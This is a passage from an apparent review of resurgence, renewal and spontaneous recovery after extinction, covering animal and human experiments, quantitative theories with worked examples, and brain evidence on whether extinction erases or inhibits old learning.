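In most of these experiments, researchers only counted responses. A few looked at the form of the behavior, which shows more about what survived treatment. Trask and colleagues describe a study by Cançado and Lattal in which pigeons or rats were first rewarded for a response on a fixed-interval 5-second schedule, which produces a pause after each reward and then faster and faster responding. When the researchers stopped rewarding the alternative response, the animals returned to this pattern, which an increase in responding alone could not have produced.

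Reed and Morgan trained three different sequences of responses, one after another. When the third stopped producing reinforcement, the behavior that returned was most like the first sequence, even though the second was more recent. General arousal doesn't easily explain why the oldest sequence would return. Winterbauer and colleagues found that training schedules that produced more pressing in phase 1 also led to more pressing in the test. The number of treatment sessions had much less effect.

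These results, together with the rats' return to their favorite levers after a change of context, suggest that extinction can leave quite detailed learning behind. They do not show that all of it survives, because the old timing would still be recognizable even if only a faint version remained.

Behavior can also return when the original and replacement rewards are different. Frye, Rung and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous nicotine exposure does not affect resurgence of alcohol seeking in rats*, trained 12 rats to press a lever for alcohol, with an inactive lever beside it as a control. For the next ten days, the alcohol lever did nothing, but the rats could pull a chain for chocolate pellets. When the chocolate stopped, they went back to the alcohol lever, although they were given no alcohol that day and the lever still did nothing. Half the rats had been receiving nicotine continuously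 from an implanted pump, and the researchers had expected these rats to relapse more. They found no difference, but with six rats in each group they could easily have missed one. In a similar experiment by Quick and colleagues, a response that had previously produced cocaine returned when food pellets stopped.

### What makes resurgence larger or smaller

The more reward an animal loses, the more it tends to return to the old behavior. Craig, Browning and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the reward in *Resurgence and alternative-reinforcer magnitude*. According to Romani's summary, rats first earned one pellet at a time for the old response, then either one or five for the alternative. Five pellets suppressed the old response more during treatment but led to more resurgence once the pellets stopped.

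Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Differential Rates of Alternative Reinforcement on Resurgence of Human Behavior*, found the same for the rate of reward in people. Rewards for the alternative response became available about every second in one group and about every three seconds in another, while a third group had extinction alone. The higher rate suppressed the old response most thoroughly, and the lower rate suppressed it only partly. When the rewards for the alternative stopped, the old response came back in both groups that had received them, but more strongly in the group with the higher rate. It did not come back in the extinction-only group.

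Evidence on reward quality is weaker. Romani describes rat experiments by Shahan's group in which responding resurged more when the rats had worked for sucrose solution than when they had worked for food pellets. To test quality in children, Romani measured how many times each child would press a button for a favorite reward and for a less preferred one. Diego kept pressing for videos until a single viewing required 500 presses, but he stopped pressing for LEGO when it required 50. The table shows the children's presses per minute on the old button in each phase.

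| Child | Reward | Old button pays | New button pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diego | Preferred | 14.3 | 0.24 | 42.2 |
| Diego | Less preferred | 29.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Daniel | Preferred | 5.5 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Daniel | Less preferred | 4.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Tilly | Preferred | 15.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Tilly | Less preferred | 12.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

Romani concludes that all three children showed more resurgence with the preferred reward. This is clear for Diego and Daniel, but Tilly's average with the preferred reward fell slightly when the new button stopped working. She still counts because Romani defined resurgence as a rise from the last treatment session to the first test session. A short rise can be missed in an average over the whole test. I still would not put much weight on her result.

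Each child earned the same reward for the old button and the new one, so the design also cannot show which button's reward quality matters. A better reward may have strengthened the original learning, made the loss of the reward more noticeable, or both.

The old behavior can also return when rewards for the alternative are reduced rather than stopped. *A Quantitative Analysis of Resurgence Following Downshifts in Alternative-Reinforcer Magnitude* (Ritchey, 2021) reports two online experiments in which people began to earn fewer points for the alternative. They resumed the old button press, and pressed more after larger cuts. In pigeons, cutting the rate of food for the alternative by 92% brought back the old response in two of three birds, but less strongly than stopping the food altogether.

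Shahan and colleagues explain why a lean alternative rarely helps, even though the animal has less to lose when the rewards stop. Suppose that two rats both press the old lever 50 times a minute before treatment. With a rich alternative, one drops to 2 presses a minute and then rebounds to 20 when the pellets stop. With a lean alternative, the other drops only to 12 and also rebounds to 20. The second rat shows less resurgence, an increase of 8 instead of 18, but it pressed six times as much during treatment and just as much in the test. If the old behavior were a child's self-injury, the smaller rebound would hardly be an improvement. The numbers are invented, but Shahan and colleagues describe this pattern in the research on the rate and size of rewards.

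Reinforcing the alternative at a low rate does not reliably prevent resurgence either. In earlier experiments, the alternative had always been reinforced more often than the original response. Winterbauer and Bouton therefore tested alternatives that were reinforced as often as the original or less often, and concluded that resurgence occurs under a wide range of conditions.

### Two changes at once

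People on computer tasks behave much like the rats and pigeons. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Ritchey's group in which volunteers pressed an on-screen button for points worth money. They pressed it more than 100 times a minute while it earned points and stopped completely while a second button earned points instead. When the second button stopped earning points, they went back to pressing the first about 40 times a minute.

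Computer tasks also make it easy to test several changes together. In the game by Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues, the students who had both the 48-hour delay and the loss of the second key clicked the old key an average of 19.7 times a minute over the test, more than any other group. The averages for the two groups with only one of these changes added up to 21.6, which was not reliably different from 19.7, so the researchers call the effects additive.

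That conclusion is reasonable but not very precise. Each test trial lasted four seconds, so 19.7 clicks a minute amounts to about five clicks per student in the whole test. Adding the two groups' rates also counts twice any clicking that would have happened without a change, so if the effects were exactly additive, the sum should be higher than the combined group's rate by that amount. The combined effect could be somewhat larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

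The short trials also help to explain why losing the alternative alone had no reliable effect on the first trial. The second key had sometimes taken up to three seconds to work, so students had only about a second of that trial to notice that it had stopped. Only the students who faced both changes clicked the old key reliably more than the unchanged group on that trial. A test long enough for one schedule can be far too short for another. Epstein's pigeon, which was used to waiting about a minute for food, took 40 minutes to go back to its old key.

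Ritchey and colleagues found that losing the alternative's reward and changing context together brought back more of the old behavior than the sum of their separate effects. Their volunteers learned to press one button in context A and a second button in context B. For the test, some returned to A and others stayed in B, and in each context the second button kept earning points for one group and stopped for another. The group with both changes pressed the first button more than the two groups with only one change combined. Adding those two groups counts twice any presses that would have happened without either change, which makes their total harder to exceed and the result more convincing.

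Other experiments on the same combination got different results. Trask and Bouton found that the two effects added up, while Sweeney and Shahan did not find that the combination increased responding beyond a single change. The depth of suppression might explain some of the disagreement. Pavlov's experiments with dogs showed that extinction can continue after responding has reached zero. If suppression is that deep, either change alone may weaken it without producing any responses, while both together bring the behavior back. The combined effect on responding would then look larger than the sum of the separate effects, even if the effects on suppression only added up. If suppression is shallow, one change may restore most of the behavior and leave little for the other to add. These experiments are therefore evidence that several changes can cause more relapse than one, but weaker evidence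 about whether the changes work in the same way.

In the computer game, the students who came back after 48 hours clicked the old key more even though the second key still worked. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues believe this is the first demonstration of spontaneous recovery while an alternative is still rewarded. A reliable alternative may therefore not be enough to keep the old behavior from returning after a break.

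### Old solutions to new problems

Going back to something that used to work is often sensible, though most of this research treats resurgence as a problem. Epstein gives the example of a doorknob that has always turned easily and suddenly doesn't. A person may turn it harder, lift it, push it down, pound on the door and shout for help, all of which have probably worked somewhere before.

Epstein and Medalie taught a pigeon to push a small flat box toward a green target and to peck a metal plate for food. They then placed the plate a few inches behind a clear wall, where the bird could reach it by stretching its neck under the wall. The box was on the bird's side, but pushing it no longer produced anything. For at least five daily sessions, the bird did not peck the box.

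The experimenters then moved the plate just out of reach. The pigeon stretched toward it repeatedly, scraped its feet and pressed against the wall. After about 30 seconds it gave the box a weak peck. At 90 seconds it pushed the box under the wall and against the plate, then pecked the box repeatedly. Nobody had trained it to push the box under a wall or toward the plate. Two other birds later did much the same.

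In another experiment, Au and Epstein taught a pigeon to push a box toward a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. When the bird could reach the banana from the floor, it ignored the box. After five days of this, they raised the banana. The bird stretched, turned in circles and looked at the box more and more often. It then pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked, all in less than four minutes.

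Epstein argues that pushing came back because reaching for the plate or the banana had stopped working. The days on which the birds left the box alone support this, because they serve the same purpose as a comparison group whose alternative behavior is still rewarded. Adding a second object that the birds had never learned to push would have shown whether frustrated pigeons just peck at whatever is nearby. Resurgence explains why the birds started pushing but, as Epstein acknowledges, not why they pushed in a useful direction. Still, if extinction had completely erased what they had learned about pushing, they would have had to relearn it before they could use it.

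Epstein suspects that resurgence helped him discover the principle. In 1981, puzzled by a pigeon that had started pushing a box again, he repeated the word "reappearance" to himself, then thought of "reoccurrence", "recurrence" and "resurgence". He and Skinner had used "resurgence" to describe what their earlier pigeons did, so the word led him to compare the two experiments. His account is weak evidence because only he could observe his own thoughts.

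His prediction about foraging is easier to test. Suppose an animal feeds at one place until the food runs out, then does the same at a second place. Standard foraging theory suggests it will next try somewhere new. Epstein predicts it will go back to the first place, and perhaps alternate between the two for a while before moving on. Going back would waste time if the food never returned, but it would work well wherever fruit ripens again or prey comes back.

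## Theories and equations that predict when behavior returns

Epstein's principle describes when old behavior returns, but not why. Later theories offer explanations, and some predict how often the behavior will occur in each session. The theories differ on what treatment does to the old learning.

### Context theory

According to Bouton's context theory, extinction makes a signal ambiguous. During training, a rat learns that a tone means shock. During extinction, it learns that the tone means no shock, but it keeps both meanings, and its surroundings determine which one it uses. The "no shock" meaning depends much more on the surroundings because the rat learned it later. The theory therefore predicts that the rat will fear the tone again in an unfamiliar room.

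The theory treats actions in much the same way. Trask and colleagues cite experiments by Todd suggesting that, during extinction, a rat learns to withhold a particular response in a particular place. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* also describes extinction as inhibiting the response rather than unlearning it.

A room could control fear in several ways, and Khoo and colleagues suggest that more than one may operate at once. The extinction room might be a general safety signal that reduces fear of anything the rat meets there. It might instead indicate which meaning of the tone applies, which psychologists call occasion setting. The training room might also frighten the rat itself, adding to any remaining fear of the tone.

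Paskewitz and colleagues describe an experiment that separates general safety from occasion setting. Rats underwent extinction with two signals, each in a different room. In the test, some rats met each signal in its own extinction room, and others met it in the other signal's extinction room. The second group was more afraid, although extinction had taken place in both rooms. As in the avoidance experiment by Campese and colleagues, the rats must have learned something about a particular signal in each room. The training room may still contribute, which would help explain why ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal.

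### Reinforcers as part of the context

Context theory can also explain resurgence, as a kind of renewal, if the reinforcers themselves are part of the context. On this account, the rat learns not to press the first lever in a context where pressing the second lever produces pellets. When the pellets stop, the context changes, and the rat presses the first lever again.

Rats use reinforcers as signals. In a 2007 experiment by Ostlund and Balleine, a free delivery of food 2 meant that response 1 would earn food 1, and a free delivery of food 1 meant that response 2 would earn food 2. After extinguishing both responses, the researchers gave the rats each food for free. Food 2 brought back response 1, which it had preceded, rather than response 2, which had earned it. This still happened after the researchers had made the foods less rewarding.

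The same food can also have opposite effects on different animals, depending on when they received it earlier. Bouton and others showed this in 1993 with rats that had learned to expect food after a tone. One group received extra food between tones only during training, and another received it only during extinction. In the final test, extra food increased the response to the tone in the first group and reduced it in the second.

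Bouton and Trask (2016) applied this idea to resurgence. Their rats earned one kind of pellet, grain or sucrose, for the first response and the other kind for the second. In the test, neither response earned anything. One group got no pellets. Another got free pellets of the kind it had earned for the second response, about every 30 seconds as before, and a third got free pellets of the kind it had earned for the first response, at the same rate. Only the pellets from the second response prevented resurgence. The rats that got pellets from the first response went back to that response as much as those that got none.

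So a steady supply of food is not enough to keep the old behavior away. However, the free pellets of the original kind might have caused reinstatement. Pellets of a kind the rats had never received would avoid this problem.

### Whether "context" explains too much

Context can now include rooms, smells, drugs, hunger, moods, elapsed time and food pellets. A critic can object that a theory with such a broad term can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can wait to see whether behavior returns and then say whether the context changed enough.

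Experiments on schedule thinning give some support to this objection. Winterbauer and Bouton (2012) gradually reduced reinforcement of the alternative response from about one pellet every 20 seconds to one every 120 seconds, and this weakened resurgence when the pellets stopped. According to context theory, this happened because the last change was hard to notice. But old responding can also rise a little during the thinning itself, and according to the theory, this happens because the rats did notice the change. Both explanations could be right, but without a separate measure of how noticeable each change was, the theory could have explained almost any result.

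The best reply is that the theory makes predictions that could prove false when the experimenter specifies the context in advance. It would have been wrong if the original pellets had suppressed the old response as effectively as the treatment pellets did. It also predicts that the order of rich and lean reinforcement matters. Schepers and Bouton (2015) gave one group of rats eight treatment sessions in which pellets for the alternative response went from one every 10 seconds to one every 20 minutes. Another group had the same schedules in reverse order. Both groups learned to withhold the old response while pellets were rare, but only the first group did so just before the test.

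As the theory predicts, both groups resurged less than rats that had a rich schedule throughout, and thinning, which eliminated resurgence, worked better than reverse thinning.

The theory still has no way to measure how different two contexts are. Rats have shown similar resurgence after earning a pellet every 10 seconds and every 30 seconds, although losing the richer supply should be a bigger change. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to explain. If the conclusion in the title of *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* is right, experimenters also can't define a context by listing what is in the room. They would have to find out which features each animal had come to rely on.

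### Behavioral momentum theory

*Behavioral Momentum Theory* (2026) calls behavioral momentum theory one of the earliest quantitative models in behavior analysis. The theory compares behavior to a moving object. The rate of responding corresponds to the object's speed, and the amount of reinforcement the animal has received in a given setting corresponds to its mass. Behavior with more mass is harder to stop.

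In a typical experiment, a pigeon pecks a key that alternates between two colors, and pecking produces food more often under one of them. The experimenter then disrupts the pecking, for example by feeding the bird before the session. Pecking falls less under the color that came with more food. Adding free food during training also makes pecking more persistent, even though it weakens the link between pecking and food. The added reward can differ from the one the animal is working for, since free food has made rats' responding for alcohol more persistent. According to the theory, persistence depends on all the reinforcement in a setting, regardless of what the animal did to get it.

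Shahan and Sweeney extended the theory to resurgence in 2011. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, use a later version of their equation:

B_t/B_0 = 10^(−t(c + dr + pR_a)/(r + R_a)^0.5)

B_0 is the average rate of the target behavior before treatment, and B_t is its rate at time t in extinction. The example below counts t in sessions. The rate of reinforcement for the target before treatment is r, and the rate for the alternative during treatment is R_a. Researchers estimate the constants c, d and p from data. The constant c is the effect of breaking the link between the target and its reinforcer. The constant d scales the effect of the change from reinforcement to extinction, which is larger when r was high, and p scales how much the alternative's reinforcers disrupt the target. The exponent 0.5 sets how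 strongly past reinforcement adds to persistence.

The terms in the numerator suppress the target behavior, and those in the denominator make it resist suppression. R_a appears in both, but when reinforcement for the alternative stops, pR_a drops out of the numerator because no more reinforcers arrive to disrupt the target. R_a stays in the denominator because the reinforcers already delivered have made the target more persistent.

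As an invented example, suppose the target used to earn 120 reinforcers an hour, the alternative now earns 120, and c = 1, d = 0.001 and p = 0.02. In the fifth treatment session, the numerator is 5 × (1 + 0.12 + 2.4) = 17.6 and the denominator is √240, or about 15.5. The target's rate is therefore 10^−1.14, or 7% of its original level. If the alternative earns no reinforcers in session six, the numerator falls to 6 × 1.12 = 6.72 and the target's rate rises to 37% of its original level.

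With extinction alone, the same equation gives 31% in session five and 24% in session six. The alternative therefore suppresses the target while it is reinforced, but when that reinforcement stops, the target is stronger than it would have been after extinction alone.

Fisher and colleagues use the equation to predict that resurgence should be greater after frequent reinforcement of the target behavior, frequent reinforcement of the alternative, or short treatment. In a clinical test, they combined less frequent reinforcement with longer treatment and found less resurgence, but they could not tell which change was responsible.

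### Where momentum theory failed

Experiments in rats have given little support to the prediction that longer treatment reduces resurgence. With the invented values above, the target should return to 43% of its original rate after 4 treatment sessions, 11% after 12 and 0.2% after 36. Winterbauer and others tested those three lengths and found no difference in resurgence. Smaller values of c and d would make the predicted decline less steep, but they would also imply that extinction alone hardly reduces responding. Shahan and colleagues report that highly controlled animal experiments can detect an effect of treatment length, but that it is too small to suggest any clinical benefit.

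The theory also can't explain the experiment with two kinds of pellets. The equation includes the rate of reinforcement but not the kind of reinforcer, so free pellets of the original kind should have prevented resurgence just as effectively as the treatment pellets did.

The theory also wrongly predicts how the order of rich and lean schedules affects resurgence. In its original form, it uses the rate of reinforcement in the last treatment session, so rats that moved from lean to rich schedules should have resurged as much as rats that had a rich schedule throughout. They resurged less. Sweeney and Shahan suggested using the average rate over all of treatment when the rate varies a lot. The order should then have made no difference, but rats that moved from rich to lean schedules resurged least.

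Some evidence also contradicts the idea that frequent reinforcement makes behavior persist. In one study by Craig and Shahan, rats that had no reinforced alternative responded less during extinction if the original response had been reinforced more often. Fisher and colleagues take the theory to predict the opposite.

### Resurgence as Choice in Context

Shahan's later theory, Resurgence as Choice in Context, treats the return of old behavior as an ordinary choice. It builds on the matching law, which states that animals divide their responses between options roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each. If one key delivers rewards twice as often as another, a pigeon makes about two-thirds of its pecks on the first key. A rat in a resurgence experiment chooses between two levers, and its choice depends on how much each is worth to it at that moment. Shahan and colleagues calculate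 these values in four steps.

The first step gives each past session a weight:

w_x = (1/t_x^c) / Σ(1/t_i^c)

Here t_x is the number of sessions from session x to the current one, counting both, and the sum runs over all sessions so far. Recent sessions therefore weigh more, but the weight of older ones never reaches zero. The exponent is c = λr + 1, where r is the average rate of reinforcement so far and λ is a constant. (This c is unrelated to the c in the momentum equation.) If λ is above zero, more frequent reinforcement makes older sessions lose weight faster.

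The second step multiplies each session's weight by its rate of reinforcement, R_x, and adds up the results:

V = Σ w_x R_x

This gives one value for the target, V_T, and another for the alternative, V_Alt. The third step turns the values into response rates:

B_T = k V_T / (V_T + d1 V_Alt + d0/A)

B_Alt = k d1 V_Alt / (V_T + d1 V_Alt + d0/A)

The constant k converts values into responses per minute. The term A represents how much the two options together invigorate the rat, and it equals a(V_T + V_Alt), where a is another constant. As both options lose value, A shrinks and d0/A grows, so the rat does less of either.

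The fourth step calculates d1 and d0, which bring in context theory's idea that reinforcers are signals. While the alternative pays, its reinforcers indicate that the target does not, and d1 shifts responding toward the alternative. If the alternative's reinforcers are absent, a rat can learn that nothing pays, and d0 shifts it toward not responding. Both terms grow with experience:

d1 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_on))

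d0 = d_m(1 − e^(−x_off))

Here x_on is the number of sessions with the alternative's reinforcers, x_off is the number without them, and d_m is the ceiling for both terms. The learning is fast, reaching 63% of the ceiling after one session and 95% after three.

### A worked example

Suppose the target earns 6 reinforcers a minute for five baseline sessions. For the next five sessions, the target earns nothing and the alternative earns 6 a minute. After that, neither earns anything. To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ = 0, so c = 1, and let a, d1 and d0 equal 1.

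By the end of baseline, the target has produced 6 reinforcers a minute in every session, so V_T is 6 and V_Alt is 0. A is also 6, which gives B_T/k = 6/(6 + 1/6) = 0.97.

At the last treatment session, the unscaled weights of the ten sessions, from most recent to oldest, are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which add up to 2.93. The five treatment sessions make up 2.28 of this total, or 78%, and the five baseline sessions make up 0.65, or 22%. V_Alt is therefore 4.68 and V_T is 1.32, so B_T/k is 1.32/(1.32 + 4.68 + 1/6) = 0.21.

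In the next session, neither lever produces reinforcers. This session carries a third of the total weight, so both values fall. V_Alt falls by 38%, to 2.88, because it depended on the most recent sessions, which have just lost the most weight. V_T depends on older sessions and falls by only 14%, to 1.13. Although V_T has fallen, it is now a larger share of the two values' total, so the target's predicted rate rises to 0.27.

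| Session | V_T | V_Alt | 1/A | B_T/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of baseline | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Last of treatment | 1.32 | 4.68 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| First without reinforcement | 1.13 | 2.88 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Fifth without reinforcement | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Twentieth without reinforcement | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.68 | 0.12 |

The target's share of the remaining value keeps growing, from 22% at the end of treatment to 45% in the twentieth session without reinforcement. But by then the two levers have so little value that not responding outweighs both.

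The theory also reproduces the weak suppression seen with a lean alternative. If the alternative had earned only 1 reinforcer a minute, B_T/k would have been 0.51 both at the end of treatment and in the first session without reinforcement.

Longer treatment reduces resurgence in this example. The rate in the first session without reinforcement is 0.27 after 5 treatment sessions and 0.07 after 20. This decline is smaller than momentum theory predicts, and a longer baseline would make it smaller still, but it is larger than the results in rats suggest.

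### What the simplified example leaves out

When λ is zero, reinforcement rate does not affect how quickly old sessions lose weight. If c were 2 instead of 1, the baseline sessions would carry less than 6% of the weight at the end of treatment, instead of 22%.

Fixing d1 and d0 at 1 leaves out what the rat learns from the presence or absence of reinforcers. Real rats press the old lever much less by the end of treatment than in the example, and then return to it more suddenly. Shahan and colleagues estimated d_m at 2.70 for rats whose alternative always produced reinforcers. Using that value for d1 lowers the target's rate at the end of treatment from 0.21 to 0.09. When the pellets stop, the signal that had been suppressing the target is gone.

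The estimate of d_m was 10.30 for rats whose alternative response was reinforced only in every other session, a treatment that eliminated resurgence. Using that value for d0 in the first session without reinforcement, and changing nothing else, lowers the calculated rate of the target response from 0.27 to 0.17. Rats that have already had sessions without pellets have learned that neither lever produces pellets in those sessions.

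The full theory accounted for 94% of the variance in their experiment, using five adjustable constants to fit 205 data points. Two of the constants were the values of d_m for the rats described above. For the three groups whose unreinforced sessions were shorter on average, the researchers assumed that d_m rises linearly with the length of the unreinforced sessions relative to the reinforced ones, instead of estimating it separately for each group. This makes the fit more convincing, but they estimated the line from the same data it was meant to explain. The theory also got some details wrong, such as predicting larger swings in target responding between reinforced and unreinforced sessions than occurred in the group where both kinds lasted equally long.

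### Rescorla-Wagner models of returning fear

Models of fear start from signals instead of levers. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the animal's fear is the sum of the weights of all the signals present, including the room. Each of those weights changes after every trial:

new weight = old weight + λ × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if it does not, and λ is now the speed of learning. Paskewitz and colleagues revise the model so that the prediction cannot fall below zero, because an animal cannot expect less than no shock.

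Suppose a tone has a weight of 1 after training, and extinction happens in a new room with a weight of 0. With λ at 0.3, the first tone without a shock lowers both weights by 0.3, to 0.7 for the tone and −0.3 for the room. Fear, the sum of the two weights, is now 0.4. The next trial lowers both by another 0.12. The weights settle at 0.5 and −0.5, where they cancel out and learning stops.

This rat shows no fear, but extinction has removed only half the tone's weight. In a different room, its fear would return to 0.5. In the original training room, any fear of the room itself would add to that.

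The revision affects what the rat learns between tones. With the prediction held at zero, the room stays a safety signal and protects what remains of the tone's weight. If the prediction could be negative, the room alone would predict −0.5, and the absence of a shock would count as worse than expected. The room's weight would then drift back toward zero, the next tone would frighten the rat again, and further extinction would gradually weaken the tone until little of its weight was left.

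Reinstatement can occur in this example too. One shock without the tone in the extinction room raises the room's weight from −0.5 to −0.2, and fear of the tone there rises from 0 to 0.3. A shock in an unrelated place would leave the room's weight unchanged.

Explaining spontaneous recovery requires the extra assumption that negative weights fade with time while positive ones do not. If the room's weight faded from −0.5 to −0.25 while the rat was away, the tone would produce a fear of 0.25 when it returned. Paskewitz and colleagues use this assumption to make a new prediction, that spontaneous recovery should depend on context.

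A model that only adds separate weights for the signal and the room cannot explain why rats fear a signal more in the room where another signal was extinguished. It also needs a weight for each combination of signal and room. Paskewitz and colleagues set the models' constants by hand and tried to reproduce only which groups showed more fear, not how much more. Their simulations therefore show that the models can explain these effects, but fitting the models to actual response rates would be a stronger test.

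### Latent-cause models

*The computational nature of memory modification* describes Bouton's view that extinction creates a new memory, which competes with the old one. Latent-cause models add a rule for when an animal starts a new memory instead of changing an old one. They assume that the animal attributes its experiences to hidden causes, or situations. After each trial it estimates whether the old situation is continuing or a new one has begun:

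P(situation given trial) ∝ P(trial given situation) × P(situation)

In a simplified example, a rat has heard ten tones, each followed by a shock, and now hears one without a shock. Situations that have come up often are more likely to come up again, so the old situation gets a weight of 10 and a new one a weight of 1. The chance of a missing shock might be 5% in the old situation and 50% in a new one, about which the rat knows nothing. Multiplying each weight by its chance gives 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for the old situation and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for a new one, so a single missing shock makes the two equally likely. After a few more missing shocks, the new situation is the better explanation. The rat then attributes the harmless tones to the new situation, and its memory of the old one stays unchanged.

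Fear returns when something makes the old situation seem more likely to the rat. A return to the training room would do this, and so would a free shock, because shocks did not happen in the extinction situation. Time can have the same effect if the rat assumes that situations usually last for a while. Soon after extinction, the harmless situation probably still holds, but after a long gap the rat has less reason to think so.

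These models also predict when extinction should change the old memory. If shocks gradually became rarer, each missing shock would be less surprising, and the rat might never infer that a new situation had begun. It would then keep revising the old memory. Bouton's finding that occasional reinforcement during extinction can slow relearning fits this prediction, but only weakly supports these models because his own theory had predicted it too.

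Latent-cause models share a weakness with context theory. The modeler decides how readily the animal infers a new situation and which features it compares, and different choices can lead the model to predict that the same experience either forms a new memory or revises an old one.

### What the theories imply about the old learning

None of these theories treats a response rate of zero as proof that the old learning is gone, but they differ about what remains.

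| Theory | The old learning after treatment | Why the behavior returns |
|---|---|---|
| Context theory | Still there, with newer learning that opposes it | The surroundings no longer match those of extinction |
| Behavioral momentum | Still there, and more persistent because of the alternative's reinforcers | The alternative's reinforcers no longer disrupt the target |
| Resurgence as Choice in Context | A reward history that counts for less as time passes | The alternative loses value faster than the target |
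| Revised Rescorla-Wagner | Partly removed and partly masked | A safety signal is missing or has faded |
| Latent-cause models | Untouched if the animal inferred a new situation, revised if it did not | The animal infers that the old situation is back |

Resurgence as Choice in Context fits the distinction between suppression and removal least well. The target's value itself falls, but only because newer sessions outweigh the old ones, which always keep some weight. In the worked example, by the twentieth session without reinforcement, V_T is less than a twentieth of its value at the end of baseline, so an animal would behave almost as if the learning were gone.

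The other theories can be hard to tell apart when behavior returns only partly. Suppose a rat's fear returns to half its original level in a new room. In the Rescorla-Wagner example, this happens because the tone has lost half its weight. Under context theory, the original learning could be intact, with fear reduced by some inhibition that the rat carried over from the extinction room.

Adding a delay can help separate these explanations. In the Rescorla-Wagner example, the extinction room becomes a safety signal that can fade with time, so waiting brings back fear there. Waiting should add nothing in a new room, which never became a safety signal. Context theory treats the delay as a second change of context, so it predicts that a new room plus a delay will bring back more responding than either alone. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues reported this result, which favors context theory over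 the simplest version of the Rescorla-Wagner model.

A defender of the Rescorla-Wagner model could reply that the two rooms share some features, such as the way the experimenter handles the rats, and that these features would also become safety signals during extinction and fade during the wait. This reply is plausible, but it is open to the same objection as a loose use of "context" unless the modeler specifies the shared features in advance.

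## Brain evidence on whether the old learning is erased or inhibited

A partial return of behavior does not show whether extinction erased the original learning or inhibited it, so neuroscientists have looked for evidence in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Learning strengthens some synapses. Erasure should undo that strengthening, whereas inhibition should leave the synapses strong while a second circuit keeps them from producing the behavior.

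Most of the evidence concerns fear, which depends on the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. When a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, the synapses that carry sound signals into the lateral amygdala become stronger. The central amygdala makes the rat freeze. Clusters of intercalated cells lie between the two areas and can quiet the central amygdala. Their activity depends partly on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

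### A circuit that holds fear back

If a second circuit suppresses fear after extinction, damaging it should bring the fear back without any new shocks. An, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*. A day after a single extinction session, they injected 13 rats with a toxin that kills intercalated cells and another 13 with a harmless version. The toxin left the first group with fewer than half as many of these cells as the second. The first group also froze more when they next heard the tone, so their fear must have survived the extinction session.

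Similar experiments have brought back drug seeking. Gass and Chandler (2013), in *The Plasticity of Extinction*, describe one in which rats sought cocaine again after researchers shut down part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. That part receives signals from the infralimbic cortex, an area of the prefrontal cortex that seems to suppress both fear and drug seeking. They also point out that extinction produces cellular changes typical of learning. This is weaker evidence for inhibition, because erasing old learning would also require neurons to change.

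The brain circuit involved in extinction depends on how extinction is done. *There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* (Goodman and Packard, 2019) reviews experiments in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Some rats then ran repeatedly to the empty food well, while others were placed beside it. Shutting down the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits, impaired extinction only in the rats that ran. Shutting down the hippocampus, which helps animals learn about places, impaired it only in the rats placed beside the well. If a researcher finds no inhibition in one circuit, it may therefore be in another.

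Results from brain scans of people are less consistent. Many studies find that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, roughly the human counterpart of the infralimbic cortex, is involved when people encounter an extinguished signal a day later. But Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, also list a study of 435 people that points to the amygdala and a parietal area instead, and one of 190 people that identified no area. *Replication study on the role of dopamine-dependent prefrontal reactivations* confirmed that people remember extinction better if their prefrontal activity pattern from extinction recurs spontaneously afterward. However, recurrence predicted memory when measured 90 minutes after extinction but not at 45 minutes, when it had in the original study.

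### Extinction soon after learning

Some of the clearest evidence of erasure comes from *Hermissenda*, a sea slug that normally crawls toward light. Spinning the slug makes it cling to the surface. After many pairings of light and spinning, the slug is slower to approach light, and light-sensitive neurons called Type B cells fire more readily. Earlier experiments by Farley's group showed that presenting the light alone reversed both changes when done 15 minutes after training, but not 23 hours after. After the early extinction, neither waiting nor more spinning brought the learned behavior back.

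Cavallo, Hamilton and Farley (2014) repeated the extinction in nervous systems removed from the slugs (*In vitro extinction learning in Hermissenda*). About two hours after training, Type B cells from trained slugs responded to light with 7.4 spikes a second, compared with about 6 in cells from control slugs. As the researchers presented the light 30 times, firing in the trained cells fell steadily. It did not fall when they waited 24 hours after training. Drugs that block phosphatases, enzymes that can reverse the chemical changes made by learning, also prevented the decline.

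This is unusually direct evidence, because Type B cells are a main storage site for this memory and help cause the change in behavior. But the trained cells ended up firing less than the control cells, so extinction did more than return them to their original state. Some of the same molecules are also involved when a slug learns that light means no spinning. Extinction may therefore have combined erasure with new learning, even within one cell.

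Rats show a similar time limit. Cavallo and colleagues cite an experiment by Mao and others in which fear learning added receptors to synapses in the amygdala. Extinction reversed this when it came one hour after learning, but not when it came 24 hours after. A new memory takes time to stabilize, so early extinction may stop it from forming properly rather than erase a finished one. Either way, the result is weak evidence about behavior that someone has practiced for years.

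Whether extinction erases fear may also depend on age. Quirk, Paré and colleagues (2010), in *Erasing fear memories with extinction training*, report that extinction seems to erase fear in very young rats. This apparent erasure stops as perineuronal nets, mesh-like coatings around neurons, develop in the amygdala. The nets could plausibly make adult memories more durable. However, young rats may be worse at learning about places. If they never noticed where extinction happened, moving them might not bring the fear back even if the memory had survived.

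### Repeated extinction sessions

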